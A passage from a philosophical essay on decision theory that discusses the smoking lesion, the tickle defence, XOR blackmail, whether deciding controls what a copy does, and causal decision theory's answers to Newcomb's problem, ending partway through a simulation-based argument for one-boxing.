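The usual candidate is the smoking lesion. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| You smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
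| You refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem. If all smokers have the lesion and no one else does, the evidential values are also the same, at $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. Under EDT, you should then not smoke, although giving up the pleasure does nothing to protect you. According to Schwarz's chapter, tobacco companies once promoted such a genetic explanation for the link between smoking and cancer, assuming that people who believed it would keep smoking. Believers who followed EDT would apparently still have had to quit.

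FDT recommends smoking because the cancer doesn't depend on your decision function. Evidentialists can't use that explanation, since they don't think such dependence matters. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells gave them another, now known as the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, you can notice the desire before you choose.

Suppose the desire raises your credence in cancer to 0.9. If the lesion affects your choice only through the desire, your credence should stay at 0.9 whether or not you smoke. Smoking is then worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 and refraining is worth $100,000, so EDT recommends smoking after all.

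The tickle defence requires you to notice every influence on your choice that carries information about the lesion. Carlsmith considers a case where a lesion makes you value smoking, and you act on your values without knowing what they are. Your act would then be new evidence about the lesion, and EDT would imply that you should refrain. Christiano accepts this result because he thinks any decision procedure can recommend bad-looking acts to someone who doesn't know a critical fact. Carlsmith is less sure, because it seems possible to avoid this mistake even with imperfect self-knowledge.

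The case is also difficult to make coherent. If everyone followed EDT, no one would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the agent must therefore live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing that they do. Although they reject EDT, they call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks Ahmed and Price have convincingly shown that such a medical case would have to be highly unusual.

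Carlsmith finds a related difficulty when he imagines someone who faces the choice repeatedly, in a population where half the people have the lesion. If she refrained a million times in a row and the correlation held, she would be free of the lesion nearly every time, despite the 50% base rate. It would then look as if her choice controlled whether she had the lesion, and refraining would no longer seem so foolish. If the correlation broke down, refraining would no longer be evidence that she was free of the lesion.

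The tickle defence may also undermine the case for one-boxing. Eells himself thought that EDT, properly understood, recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor based her forecast on your beliefs and desires, and you can already feel which choice they incline you toward, your final choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box. Abram Demski reports a similar finding in *CDT=EDT?*, a series of posts arguing that the two theories coincide in the cases that matter most.

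The tickle defence is less convincing when the predictor runs a copy of you. It removes a correlation only when you can observe whatever produces it, and you can't observe the result of a calculation you haven't finished. You might know every belief and desire that goes into the calculation, and know that the copy has the same ones, without yet knowing what the calculation will yield. Until you know, your choice is still evidence of what the copy chooses.

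### XOR blackmail

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised a problem in 2015 to which the tickle defence does not apply. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A perfectly reliable and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a certain letter. In the letter, she asks for $1,000 and explains that she sent it because exactly one of two things is true: either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay. (Logicians call "one or the other but not both" XOR.) You receive the letter and must decide whether to pay.

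| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| You would pay if you got the letter | No letter; you lose $1,000,000 | Letter; you lose $1,000 |
| You would refuse if you got the letter | Letter; you lose $1,000,000 | No letter; you lose nothing |

Once you have the letter, only two outcomes are possible. Either you pay and have no termites, losing $1,000, or you refuse and have termites, losing $1,000,000. Paying is conclusive evidence that you have no termites, so EDT recommends it. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, because paying has no effect on the termites and your decision function doesn't control them either.

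Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an evidentialist will pay even if she knows herself perfectly, including her motives, because the letter guarantees the link between paying and a sound house. If 1% of houses have termites and the predictor tries this on everyone, people who would refuse lose $10,000 on average, while people who would pay lose $10,990. The payers lose more because they have termites just as often and also receive the letter, and pay, whenever they don't.

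An evidentialist could reply that the right group to consider is people who have received the letter, since she now has it. In that group, everyone who pays has a sound house and everyone who refuses has an infested one. But paying does worse among people in general, so a defender of "Why ain'cha rich?" has to explain which group should count.

Isaacs and Levinstein raise the same kind of problem for EDT without a predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin, and if it lands tails they will torture their prisoner, John. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes red or green. Red indicates tails and green indicates heads, each with 90% reliability. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will also be red. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees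 red.

If John doesn't pay, a red light should make him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the light may be red only because he rigged the device earlier, so it is a weaker sign of torture. In a version with bright and dim lights, which Isaacs and Levinstein use to avoid disputes about how to reason when two experiences are indistinguishable, paying lowers his credence in torture to about 86.7%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, provided he cares enough about torture for this difference to be worth a dollar. Yet half of all payers face torture, the same proportion as among non-payers. Paying would only make the red light more frequent, and therefore weaker evidence of torture.

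The example is especially relevant to shared computation because John's choices match, as twins' choices do, through reasoning the same way both times. Isaacs and Levinstein say the case also works with twins in place of one man who loses his memory. The match makes paying good news about the coin, but it is hard to see how it gives John any reason to pay.

Ahmed had answered the ostrich charge in 2021 by distinguishing several things it could mean. He reserves the charge for theories that recommend manipulating your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes you think everything is wonderful. EDT does not recommend doing that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill, but think John's payment is a mistake whatever we call it.

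A more substantial answer is for the evidentialist to ask which plan she would have wanted to follow before the letter came, instead of whether to pay now that it has. Carlsmith notes that planning to refuse is then clearly better, since it reduces the number of letters and leaves the risk of termites unchanged. The same approach works for John, who before seeing any light should be 50% confident of torture whichever plan he considers. But it gives up part of EDT's original appeal, because EDT was supposed to use the utility you should expect given everything you know when you choose, including that the letter has come.

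Carlsmith also warns against concluding that paying over something that has already happened is always foolish. In a variant, the predictor sends everyone a letter once a year. Beforehand, she puts termites only in the houses of people she predicts will refuse to pay. By the time the letter comes, it is too late to prevent the termites, as in the original problem. But people who would pay lose $1,000 a year, while people who would refuse get termites every year. Carlsmith finds paying much more sensible in this case.

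### Acts that you are certain not to perform

Your credence in a state S given an act A is usually defined as

Cr(S | A) = Cr(S and A) ÷ Cr(A)

If you are certain that you won't perform A, the probability of any outcome given A is zero divided by zero, and EDT seems unable to assign the act a value. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) acknowledged that his earlier defence of EDT had left out this important argument for CDT. People are rarely certain what they will do, but shared computation makes the problem harder to avoid, because if a predictor can work out your choice by examining your program, you might be able to do the same.

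Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with a choice between $1 and $100. In their formulation, EDT ignores any act that has probability zero. An agent who is certain that she will take the $1 therefore can't consider taking the $100, so she takes the $1 and her belief turns out to be true. Wolfgang Spohn had made the general point in 1977 that an evidential agent with extreme enough prior beliefs about her own acts can be led to do anything. In Newcomb's problem, she will take one box or both, whichever she is certain she will take.

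Schwarz rejects the two assumptions that he thinks lie behind this argument. The first is that a conditional probability is undefined whenever its condition has probability zero. He says many people have disputed this, from Andrei Kolmogorov to Alan Hájek. If a dart lands at a random point on a round board, the probability that it lands exactly on the vertical line through the centre is zero. But if it does land on that line, the probability that it is in the upper half is surely one half. The second assumption is that an act with an undefined value must be worse than an act with a defined one, which Schwarz sees no reason to believe.

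This reply shows that the conditional probability can exist, but not what its value should be. For the dart, the symmetry of the board determines the value. An agent who is already certain that the program she shares with her copy outputs "cooperate" has no comparable basis for deciding what to believe about the copy on the supposition that she defects. The evidential formula does not specify whether she should suppose that the program had a different output, in which case the copy defects too, or that her own body failed to carry out the program's output, in which case the copy still cooperates.

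Allowing for a small chance of error can make matters worse. Yudkowsky and Soares add cosmic rays to the choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a ray reverses the agent's choice, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, she will take it, because she will regard taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her and that she will lose $900 overall.

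The same thing can happen in the twin's dilemma. Suppose the agent is certain her program outputs "cooperate", and only a rare fault in her own hardware could make her defect. Defecting would then be evidence only of a fault in her own machine, and her copy would almost certainly still cooperate. By the evidential formula, defecting is worth about $1,001,000 and cooperating about $1,000,000, so she defects. Her copy reasons in the same way, and each of them gets $1,000. EDT recommends cooperating only if she is still unsure what her program will output and her conditional beliefs treat that output as shared with her copy.

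## Whether deciding controls what a copy does

Several writers hold that your decision determines what your copy does, rather than only revealing it. If they are right, when an agent who is certain that her program outputs "cooperate" supposes that she defects, she should suppose that her copy defects too.

### Ensuring without causing

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He pushes his hand against it and feels flesh instead of glass. The universe is symmetrical and fully deterministic, and he is touching the hand of his double. If he kills a bird with a stone, his double kills another bird at the same moment.

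Leslie claims that by deciding to throw his stone, he can ensure that the second bird dies. He calls this kind of ensuring quasi-causation. The double's own arm still throws the second stone, and if both men run from snakes, each runs because of his own fear. Leslie's decision would give him evidence of the second bird's death, but he insists that it would also be true that if he were to throw, the double would throw.

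Unlike causation, quasi-causation runs in both directions, so the double also quasi-causes Leslie's throw. Quasi-causation can also run backward in time. Suppose Newcomb's predictor has a computer model of you and your surroundings that runs faster than you do. If you leave the thousand, you quasi-cause the model to have left its simulated thousand earlier. The predictor saw the model do this and so put the million in the box, which is ordinary causation. The model's own earlier states caused its choice, but Leslie sees no conflict, because an event can have both a cause and any number of quasi-causes.

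In *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, Schmidt (1998) describes tiny beings who observe the particles in a player's body so precisely that they can predict his choice. Schmidt argues that the player really does influence what the beings did in the past. Leslie thinks backward causation is too strange to accept, and that quasi-causation serves the same purpose without it.

Quasi-causation also comes in degrees. If a computer model of you is wrong 8% of the time, it makes no difference to your choice whether the errors come from an unsteady power supply or a crude model. Even a tiny correlation can matter when the stakes are very unequal. If defecting could add only one minute to a million minutes of freedom, then under Lewis's formula, cooperating is better whenever the probability that your partner's choice matches yours is above 0.5000005.

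Leslie applies this to voting. If all the Democrats were exactly like you in everything that affects whether they vote, your staying in bed would cause the party to lose one vote but would ensure that it lost tens of millions. Real Democrats differ from you, but a slight shared tendency among several million people could still bring out a hundred or more. Some Republicans share your reluctance to get up, so your voting would tend to bring them out too. In the symmetrical universe, a murderer causes one death and ensures a second, and Leslie finds no strong reason to treat this quasi-causal responsibility as morally different from the ordinary kind.

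Leslie argues against dominance reasoning by replacing the copy with an actor who tries to imitate your moves and occasionally fails. In the usual four-cell table, defecting still looks better whatever the actor does. But defecting would be foolish, because the actor will almost certainly defect too. Leslie concludes that dominance reasoning also fails against a copy. A causal decision theorist can agree about the actor, because your moves influence the actor's, and still deny that they influence a copy's. The example shows only that quasi-causation would undermine dominance reasoning if it counted as influence.

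Leslie doesn't extend quasi-causation to everything that is correlated with an act. If one person swallows twenty aspirins as a cure and another swallows twenty to die, neither quasi-causes the other's act, because the resemblance has no basis in their natures. If a gene leads people to smoke and also gives them a disease, your smoking may quasi-cause your identical twin to smoke, but not to have the gene or the disease. Leslie therefore avoids EDT's difficulty with the smoking lesion, though it is less clear that his definition entitles him to. In a deterministic universe, "if I were to smoke, I would have had the gene" can sound as good as "if I were to throw, he would throw". Leslie simply says that quasi-causation holds between acts with similar causes, and never between an act and those causes.

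### Choosing a past that you cannot change

The computer scientist Gary Drescher extends the claim to the causes of an act. In *Good and Real* (2006), he tries to reconcile choice with a mechanical universe. He describes choosing as working out what would be the case if you took each act, then selecting an act based on which result you prefer. Clark's review, also called *Good and Real*, quotes his argument that an outcome being determined in advance doesn't show that you didn't choose, just as it doesn't show that a motor didn't exert force. Drescher calls the relation between an act and the end it serves a "subjunctive means-end relation", which need not be causal.

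Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* contains the clearest example. He defines a property P that a state of the universe has if the laws of physics, applied to that state, imply that his right hand will be raised a billion years later. If he wants the universe to have had P a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand. Raising it neither changes nor causes the ancient state. But he claims to have exactly as much choice about whether that state had P as about whether he raises his hand, because he can't reasonably expect one without the other.

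In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith argues from a case in which you are a deterministic program with a distant copy, and each of you has a whiteboard. If you want certain words to appear on the copy's board, you only have to write them on your own. You would fail to make the two boards differ even if someone offered you ten million dollars to do it. Many correlations are less robust than this. The link between smoking and a lesion, for example, might well disappear among people who smoked just to test it, but the boards will match whatever your motive for writing.

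Carlsmith says the copy is in this sense your puppet. The comparison is imperfect, because a real puppet's strings work no matter who pulls them, while the copy matches only what comes out of the calculation you share. If a technician entered only your room and wiped your board, the words on the copy's board would stay there. If she grabbed your arm and moved it, the copy's arm would not move.

Carlsmith traces this apparent magic to compatibilism, the view that you can act freely even if earlier events and the laws of nature determine what you do. Suppose the authorities copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday. Your state on Monday and your code already determine which button you will press. If compatibilism is true, you are still free on Friday to press either one, even though only one of these acts is consistent with that state and code. So, in some sense, you are free to choose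 what they lead to. Opponents of compatibilism find this conclusion absurd and argue that nobody in a deterministic world is free, because nobody can choose the past. Carlsmith accepts the conclusion. Ahmed's bets on the past, in which an agent gambles directly on such earlier facts, raise the same issue in a simpler form.

Carlsmith distinguishes controlling the past from changing it. What happened on Monday doesn't become different on Friday, the way a fridge's contents can change from milk to juice. But if the world is deterministic, you can't change the future in that way either, and you still control part of it. So the fact that Monday is already fixed doesn't by itself show that you can't control it.

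This removes an objection, but it doesn't explain what the control consists in. Compatibilists often say that you control your hand because your wishes and reasoning make it move. But your reasoning on Friday doesn't produce your state on Monday or move the copy's hand. Drescher acknowledges this kind of gap in his own view. He says a fully convincing case would need a theory of the "would be-if" relation between acts and outcomes, which his talk doesn't provide. He adds that the view in his book could be seen as "a modified evidentialist theory".

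### Seeing yourself as the computation

Nate Soares, replying to Carlsmith, argues that control over a copy seems magical only because Carlsmith uses "you" to mean a single body. If two bodies run the same mind and have had the same observations, Soares doubts there is any further fact about which of them is you. On his view, you are the pattern that both bodies follow, so when you act, both move without either controlling the other.

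In ordinary life, people share much less than a whole mind. Soares imagines that he and Carlsmith play a game in which each should hunt a stag if he expects the other to do the same. Both notice this, do the same small calculation and hunt the stag. That calculation determines both choices, but neither player controls the other. If each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the pictures were identical, the drawings would probably differ, because they would depend on many personal details. Soares therefore distinguishes a person from his decision algorithm, a smaller part of him that may also run elsewhere.

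On this view, Soares's decision algorithm controls what follows from it wherever it runs, though Soares does not personally control the past. The algorithm may have run in the past, for example when a predictor worked out what he would do, but it controls nothing that happened before its earliest run. It therefore does not control the state of the universe a billion years ago in Drescher's example, unless something was already running it then.

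Carlsmith answered that the situation would still feel magical to him, since he identifies with his whole self, and that the two of them might soon be debating the best way to talk. But the choice of words affects the argument. If you are the computation, then both acts are yours and each has ordinary effects where it takes place, so you don't need quasi-causation to connect them. Even a causal decision theorist would have both players cooperate if she could choose for both at once.

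But she need not think of herself as the computation that runs in both rooms. She may say that the person asking what to do is the one in this room, who can move only her own hand. The payoffs also go to two separate players, each of whom cares only about her own money, and not to the computation they share. This makes no difference in the twin's dilemma, where matching choices always pay both players the same amount, but it shows that Soares has changed who is choosing as well as how the choices are related.

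### If you control the copy, it controls you

Anything that gives you control over the copy also gives the copy control over you. But control normally runs one way, as when a driver steers a car. Explanation usually does too. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse. If your cooperation brings about the copy's and the copy's brings about yours, it is hard to see how either act could be the source of the other.

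Leslie and Carlsmith both accept the symmetry. Leslie relies on it, because without it, millions of voters who each quasi-caused millions of others to vote would produce an absurd number of votes. Carlsmith concludes that neither twin is a puppet and that both are free, although they always move together. These replies avoid a contradiction but give up the one-way dependence that words such as "control" and "bring about" suggest.

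A decision may not need one-way dependence. Richard Jeffrey, in the chapter *Decision*, asks how changes in your probabilities over time show that you regard one of two correlated events as promoting the other. Roughly, you treat A as promoting B if your probabilities for B given A and for B given not-A stay the same as you become more or less confident of A.

Suppose you think there is a 99% chance that your twin will match you, whichever act you choose. As you deliberate, your credence that you will cooperate rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Your credence that the twin will cooperate if you do stays at 0.99, but your credence that you will cooperate if the twin does rises from about 0.92 to 0.999. By Jeffrey's test, you regard your choice as promoting the twin's, and not the reverse. By the same calculation, the twin can regard its choice as promoting yours. The relation between the acts is symmetrical,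 but each of you sees your own act as promoting the other's because you each start from your own deliberation.

The result assumes that the 99% stays constant while you change your mind, which is reasonable only if the thoughts that move you also move the twin. If a noise that only you can hear inclines you towards defecting, you should be less confident that the twin will match you. Jeffrey's test also concerns how you see the relation between two events, so it can't show that one really depends on the other.

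### Nothing makes a sum come out as it does

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that your decision function, like the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, has the same value in every possible world. A clerk who adds the two numbers discovers that the total is 7,336 but doesn't cause it to be, because it could not have been anything else. Similarly, it seems you can work out the value of your decision function but not bring it about.

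One reply is that your act is not a necessary truth. A commenter on Drescher's talk accused him of a fallacy about the scope of "impossible". In a deterministic universe, it is impossible for the laws and the earlier state to be as they are while the agent acts differently, but it doesn't follow that it is impossible for the agent to act differently. Similarly, anything that correctly runs your program on your input will necessarily cooperate, but you might have defected, because you might have run another program or run this one incorrectly.

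This makes your act contingent, but it doesn't connect the act to the copy's. If your program had changed after the copying, or your hardware had failed, you would have defected while the copy still cooperated. If your program had been different before the copying, the copy would have inherited the difference. But then your choice on Friday would have to settle what you were like on Monday, which is what Carlsmith was trying to establish. The remaining option is to suppose that the same program, running correctly on the same input, had a different output. The copy's act would then change with yours, but you would be supposing something impossible. It is disputed whether an agent can learn anything useful from such counterpossibles.

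Drescher's comparison with a motor doesn't answer the objection either. It shows that a calculation can really take place even though its result was inevitable. But the run of the calculation that moves your hand is separate from the one that moves the copy's hand.

### Two acts that depend on one function

Even if your act and the copy's both depend on the function, neither has to depend on the other. Two children may both resemble their grandmother without either inheriting their looks from the other. Perhaps both acts are likewise results of one mathematical fact.

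Causal graphs make this alternative precise. Such a graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that directly depend on it. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) considers two calculators given the same input. If the graph contains only physical variables, it wrongly makes the two results independent once you know the state of each calculator. Someone who hasn't yet done the calculation can still learn one result from the other. The paper corrects this by adding a node for the abstract result of the calculation, with an arrow to each calculator's display but no arrow between the displays.

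In a graph of the twin's dilemma, the shared function replaces the sum and the two acts replace the displays. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside while leaving alone everything that isn't downstream of it. Intervening on your act therefore leaves the copy's act as it was, as when the technician moves your arm, while intervening on the function changes both acts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) distinguishes the same two options for changing your policy. You could change only what your own source code physically produces, which leaves the copy the same, or you could change how that code runs in all cases, which affects the copy too. The paper calls a graph that represents the second option "logical-causal", to distinguish it from a graph of physical causes.

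The choice between these graphs depends on what deciding sets. If it sets only your own act, your decision is a symptom of the function's value, much as smoking is a symptom of the lesion. If it sets the function's value, it also determines what the copy does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the idea of treating exact copies as entirely under your "logical control", with control dropping off sharply as the logical correlation weakens. This would show an agent which graph to use with an exact copy, but it doesn't explain why she should think that she sets the function's value.

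You can't find out the function's value without doing the reasoning that makes up your decision, or something equivalent to it, whereas a smoker might detect a lesion from her desires. This makes it more natural to say that you settle the function's value by deciding. But the clerk also can't find out her total without doing the addition, or something equivalent to it, and nobody says that she settles the other clerk's total.

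Drescher faces this problem when he applies his view to two strangers who can both find the correct solution to the prisoner's dilemma. He says that if he cooperated, that would be what correct solvers do, so the other player would cooperate too. He compares this to predicting someone's answer to a sum by doing the sum himself. But if he wrote down the wrong total, he wouldn't expect that person to get it wrong too. So when he supposes that he defects, he must suppose that defecting is the correct solution, not that he has made a mistake. To justify that, he would have to show that the correct solution depends on his choice, unlike the correct total of a sum, which stays the same whatever anyone writes.

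### Dependence that is not causal

*Noncausal connections* (Kim, 1974) argues that causation is only one of several ways in which one event can determine another. For example, when Socrates died in prison, his wife Xanthippe, who was at home, immediately became a widow. She became a widow because he died, but no causal process travelled across Athens to make her one. A causal decision theorist who says that reasons to act always run through causes therefore needs to explain why other kinds of determination can't provide them.

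Suppose that an admirer of Socrates' wife, Xanthippe, wanted her to be a widow. He would then have had a reason, though a wicked one, to poison Socrates, even though the link between Socrates' death and her becoming a widow isn't causal. Many acts serve their ends in a similar way. When a chess player checkmates her opponent by moving her queen, the move is itself the checkmate, given the rules and the position of the other pieces, and doesn't cause the checkmate as a later event. Raising your hand at a meeting may likewise constitute voting.

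So a sensible causal theory must count an act's effects in the narrow sense, and also whatever the act and those effects amount to. This small concession doesn't extend to the copy. Xanthippe's widowhood consists in her husband's having died, and the checkmate consists in the move and its setting, but the copy's pressing of its button doesn't consist in your pressing yours. The copy's press has its own physical causes, and it would have happened even if someone had switched you off a moment earlier.

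Mathematical explanations fit more closely. In 2013 Marc Lange gave the example of a mother who fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by three. Lange thinks such an explanation works by showing that the result was more strongly necessary than any causal law could make it. The match between two calculators, or between you and your copy, seems to have an explanation of this kind. But this kind of explanation rules out anyone's influence. Two mothers in different towns both fail because 23 isn't divisible by three, and neither mother's failure brings about the other's.

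Alexander Reutlinger holds that non-causal explanations, like causal ones, show how one thing would have differed if another had. For example, Leonhard Euler showed that nobody in eighteenth-century Königsberg could walk through the city and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once, because each of the four parts of the city had an odd number of bridges. If the city had had one bridge fewer, the walk would have been possible. The fact about the twins that corresponds to the number of bridges is that they run the same program. This explains why they match, but neither of them can choose on Friday whether they run the same program.

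Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley go further in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017) and consider changes to the mathematics itself. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years, and according to one biological theory they benefit because 13 is prime, so they emerge less often in the same years as predators that also appear periodically. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley argue that if 13 had not been prime, the cicadas would not have had a 13-year cycle. If conditionals like this make sense, so does the claim that both twins would have defected if the value of their shared function had been "defect".

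This is the best support the debate offers for the argument from shared computation, but it supports only the claim that both acts depend on the function, not that one act depends on the other. It also does not show that an agent can affect the function's value. The cicadas' life cycle may depend on whether 13 is prime, but someone who wanted to change the life cycle would have no reason to try to change whether 13 is prime.

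### What it takes to promote an end

Another approach starts from reasons instead of causes. Mark Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) argues that you have a reason to do something if it would promote an end you desire. On his account, an act promotes an end if it makes the end more likely than doing nothing would. Stephen Finlay instead compares doing the act with not doing it. Jeff Behrends and Joshua DiPaolo objected to both accounts in 2011, arguing that an act can promote an end without making it more likely by either comparison. The problem is clearest when a backup would have secured the end anyway.

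These accounts differ over the baseline, but the twin's dilemma depends more on what "more likely" means. If it means more likely given that you act, cooperating promotes your getting the million, because you are almost certain to get it if you cooperate and almost certain not to if you defect. But on that reading, not smoking also promotes your being free of a lesion you can't detect. If an act must help to cause the end, or at least to constitute it, neither act promotes its end.

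| What it takes for an act to promote an end | Cooperating, to get the million from a copy | Refraining, to be free of an undetected lesion |
|---|---|---|
| The end is more probable given the act | Yes | Yes |
| The act helps to cause or constitute the end | No | No |
| Deciding on the act settles a calculation on which the end depends | Yes | No |

Only the last account separates the two cases, as Leslie wanted quasi-causation to do. But it would be circular to adopt the account because it separates them and then use it to show that the twin's cooperation gives you a reason to cooperate.

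Harold Noonan's *Two-boxing is irrational* argues against causal decision theory by asking what aim a person could have in taking both boxes once she believes she will. She can't be aiming at the million, since she expects the closed box to be empty. Noonan thinks her only remaining aim is to get more than she would have got by taking one box, and that this aim can't justify an act by itself. A causal decision theorist could answer that she simply wants more money and that taking the thousand gives her a thousand more. That answer again assumes that the closed box would have had the same contents if she had left the thousand.

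### The extra premise

The evidential argument for cooperating needs only the premise that your act is strong evidence of the copy's, which a causal decision theorist can accept. The control argument adds a premise that she rejects:

*In deciding, you settle the value of your decision function for your situation, and not just what your own body does. So if you were to decide differently, the function would have a different value wherever it is computed.*

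This premise doesn't require your act to cause the copy's act, and it is consistent with the symmetry between you and the copy. It also allows both acts to depend on the function without either depending on the other, provided that you decide the function's value. It is much stronger than the claim that the copy will match you, because the copy would also match you if your decision were only a symptom of that value.

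Carlsmith's whiteboards make a strong case that you and your twin will match whatever you try. They don't establish the premise that the value of the function you both compute is up to you, because you would match just as well if each of you were only finding out that value. Better support for the premise is that you can't find out the value without going through the reasoning by which you decide. That gives you grounds to treat the value as open while you deliberate. To conclude that it is also up to you, you must accept either that a necessary truth can be up to someone, or that settling the value in the only sense available to a reasoner is enough for practical purposes.

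## The causal theorist's refusal and the difficulty of determinism

Causal decision theorists reject both of these ideas. They think your decision settles only what your body does and what that causes. The closed box is already full or empty, and nothing you do will make a distant copy press one button instead of the other.

### A friend who can see into the closed box

Suppose a friend can see what is in the closed box and wants you to get as much money as possible. Whether the box is full or empty, you will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so she would tell you to do that. You know this in advance, so you don't need to ask her. The example comes from Drescher, and Carlsmith admits in *Can you control the past?* that he finds it appealing, although he favours one-boxing. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes a similar argument about a better-informed version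 of yourself. If you knew what was in the closed box, you would take both boxes, so it seems you should take both now.

Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, uses such a friend to express the basic intuition behind the theory. He imagines Fred, who cares only about your interests and knows everything except what you will choose and what your choice will cause. Let K be everything Fred knows and V the value of the outcome for you. If you do A, the value Fred expects is E[V | A and K], the average of V given the act and his knowledge. Ideally, you would make the choice that Fred would be most pleased to hear about. You don't know K, but you can average Fred's expectation over the possibilities for K, weighting each by your credence in it. This gives the causal formula for expected utility.

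Fred's preference is the same whether the predictor is mediocre or perfect. It is also the same if a copy of you replaces the predictor, because Fred knows which button the copy will press, and whichever it is, you get $1,000 more by defecting. A causal theorist can therefore grant that you and the copy are certain to match. You can infer the copy's choice from your own, but your choice doesn't cause the copy's, so the probability that the copy cooperates is the same when calculating the expected value of cooperating as when calculating that of defecting. A two-boxer who is sure that the predictor never errs will expect the closed box to be empty, and she takes the $1,000 because she thinks it is all the money there is.

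In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis says the two sides are persuaded by different conditionals. One-boxers are convinced by "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", while Lewis is convinced by a conditional about what would happen, namely that if he left the thousand behind, he would have $1,000 less. He sets aside "backtracking" conditionals, which revise the past to fit the supposed act.

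Carlsmith takes another example from Drescher, which instead favours taking one box. Before the real game, you may practise with play money as often as you like. Every time you take one box, it is full, and every time you take both, the closed one is empty. Even if you change your mind at the last moment, or decide by the number of letters in your next sentence, the predictor is still right. Carlsmith expects that when the real money appears, you will feel that only two outcomes are available. A causal theorist will answer that whenever you took one box, you could have had another thousand by taking both. Carlsmith says he has no especially deep response to this, and he grants that the example works best with a predictor who can anticipate even your most arbitrary ways of deciding.

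### "Why ain'cha rich?"

When one-boxers point out that they end up richer, causal theorists answer that two-boxers never had a chance of the million. Lewis says the predictor had reserved the millions for people who would choose irrationally. He prefers the term "pre-rewards" for what she does, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward. Carlsmith explains the reply by comparing each group's options. Two-boxers nearly always choose between nothing and $1,000 and take the $1,000, while one-boxers nearly always choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and take the smaller sum.

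James Joyce gives the same answer in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) through Rachel, a two-boxer. She says she isn't rich because she isn't the kind of person the predictor expected to refuse the thousand. She can even wish she were that kind of person and still think that everyone, of either kind, should take the thousand.

Lewis doesn't claim that this reply should convince his opponents. He asks whether one-boxers must at least agree that a good enough predictor could arrange for irrational people to get rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagines that the predictor announces she will leave a million if and only if she predicts a choice that is irrational by the evidential standard. If taking one box is irrational by that standard, her policy makes it excellent evidence of a million, and so makes it rational. The same happens if taking both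 is irrational. If the two choices are tied, she never leaves a million, so taking both is better by a thousand and they aren't tied. Every case leads to a contradiction, so her policy is impossible. An evidentialist can therefore consistently deny that irrational choices are ever foreseeably rewarded, and Lewis calls the dispute a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument from riches cannot settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

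Yudkowsky and Soares try to resolve the dispute by asking which problems are fair. They agree that some problems reward bad theories. A predictor could give a million to everyone who follows "alphabetical decision theory", which says to pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that would be no argument for the theory. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because its predictor responds only to which boxes she expects you to take, not to how you reach your decision. Schwarz answers that a causal theorist will not call it fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the closed box, which the agent can't control.

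The two sides disagree about which comparison measures success. One-boxers do better among everyone who enters the game, but two-boxers do better among people whose boxes have the same contents, whether full or empty. *Newcomb University* notes that causal theorists can defend an agent who does badly by saying that only bad outcomes were available to him, while their opponents can propose a different notion of what is available. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create over the long run, not how much they have. That measure credits two-boxers with the extra thousand but doesn't credit one-boxers with the million.

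Evidentialists' winnings in Newcomb's problem may not vindicate their theory in any case. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that they don't, because the success does not generalise. In XOR blackmail, for example, people who would pay end up poorer on average.

### One-boxing for causal reasons

Some people have tried to collect the million without giving up causal decision theory. Carlsmith discusses one such attempt and mentions that Scott Aaronson and Andrew Critch have made similar suggestions. Suppose the predictor runs a very detailed simulation of you. The simulated person must be unable to tell that he is simulated. If he could tell, say from a sign on his wall, he could take one box while the real person, who sees no sign, took both, and the prediction would be wrong. So you can't tell either. You may be the simulation, and in that case your choice causes the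 predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

Suppose you give this a probability of one half and are initially 99% confident that both versions of you will take one box. Both versions care only about how much money the real one gets.

| | If you are the simulation | If you are real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,010 | $990,000 | $995,005 |
| You take both boxes | $10 | $991,000 | $495,505 |

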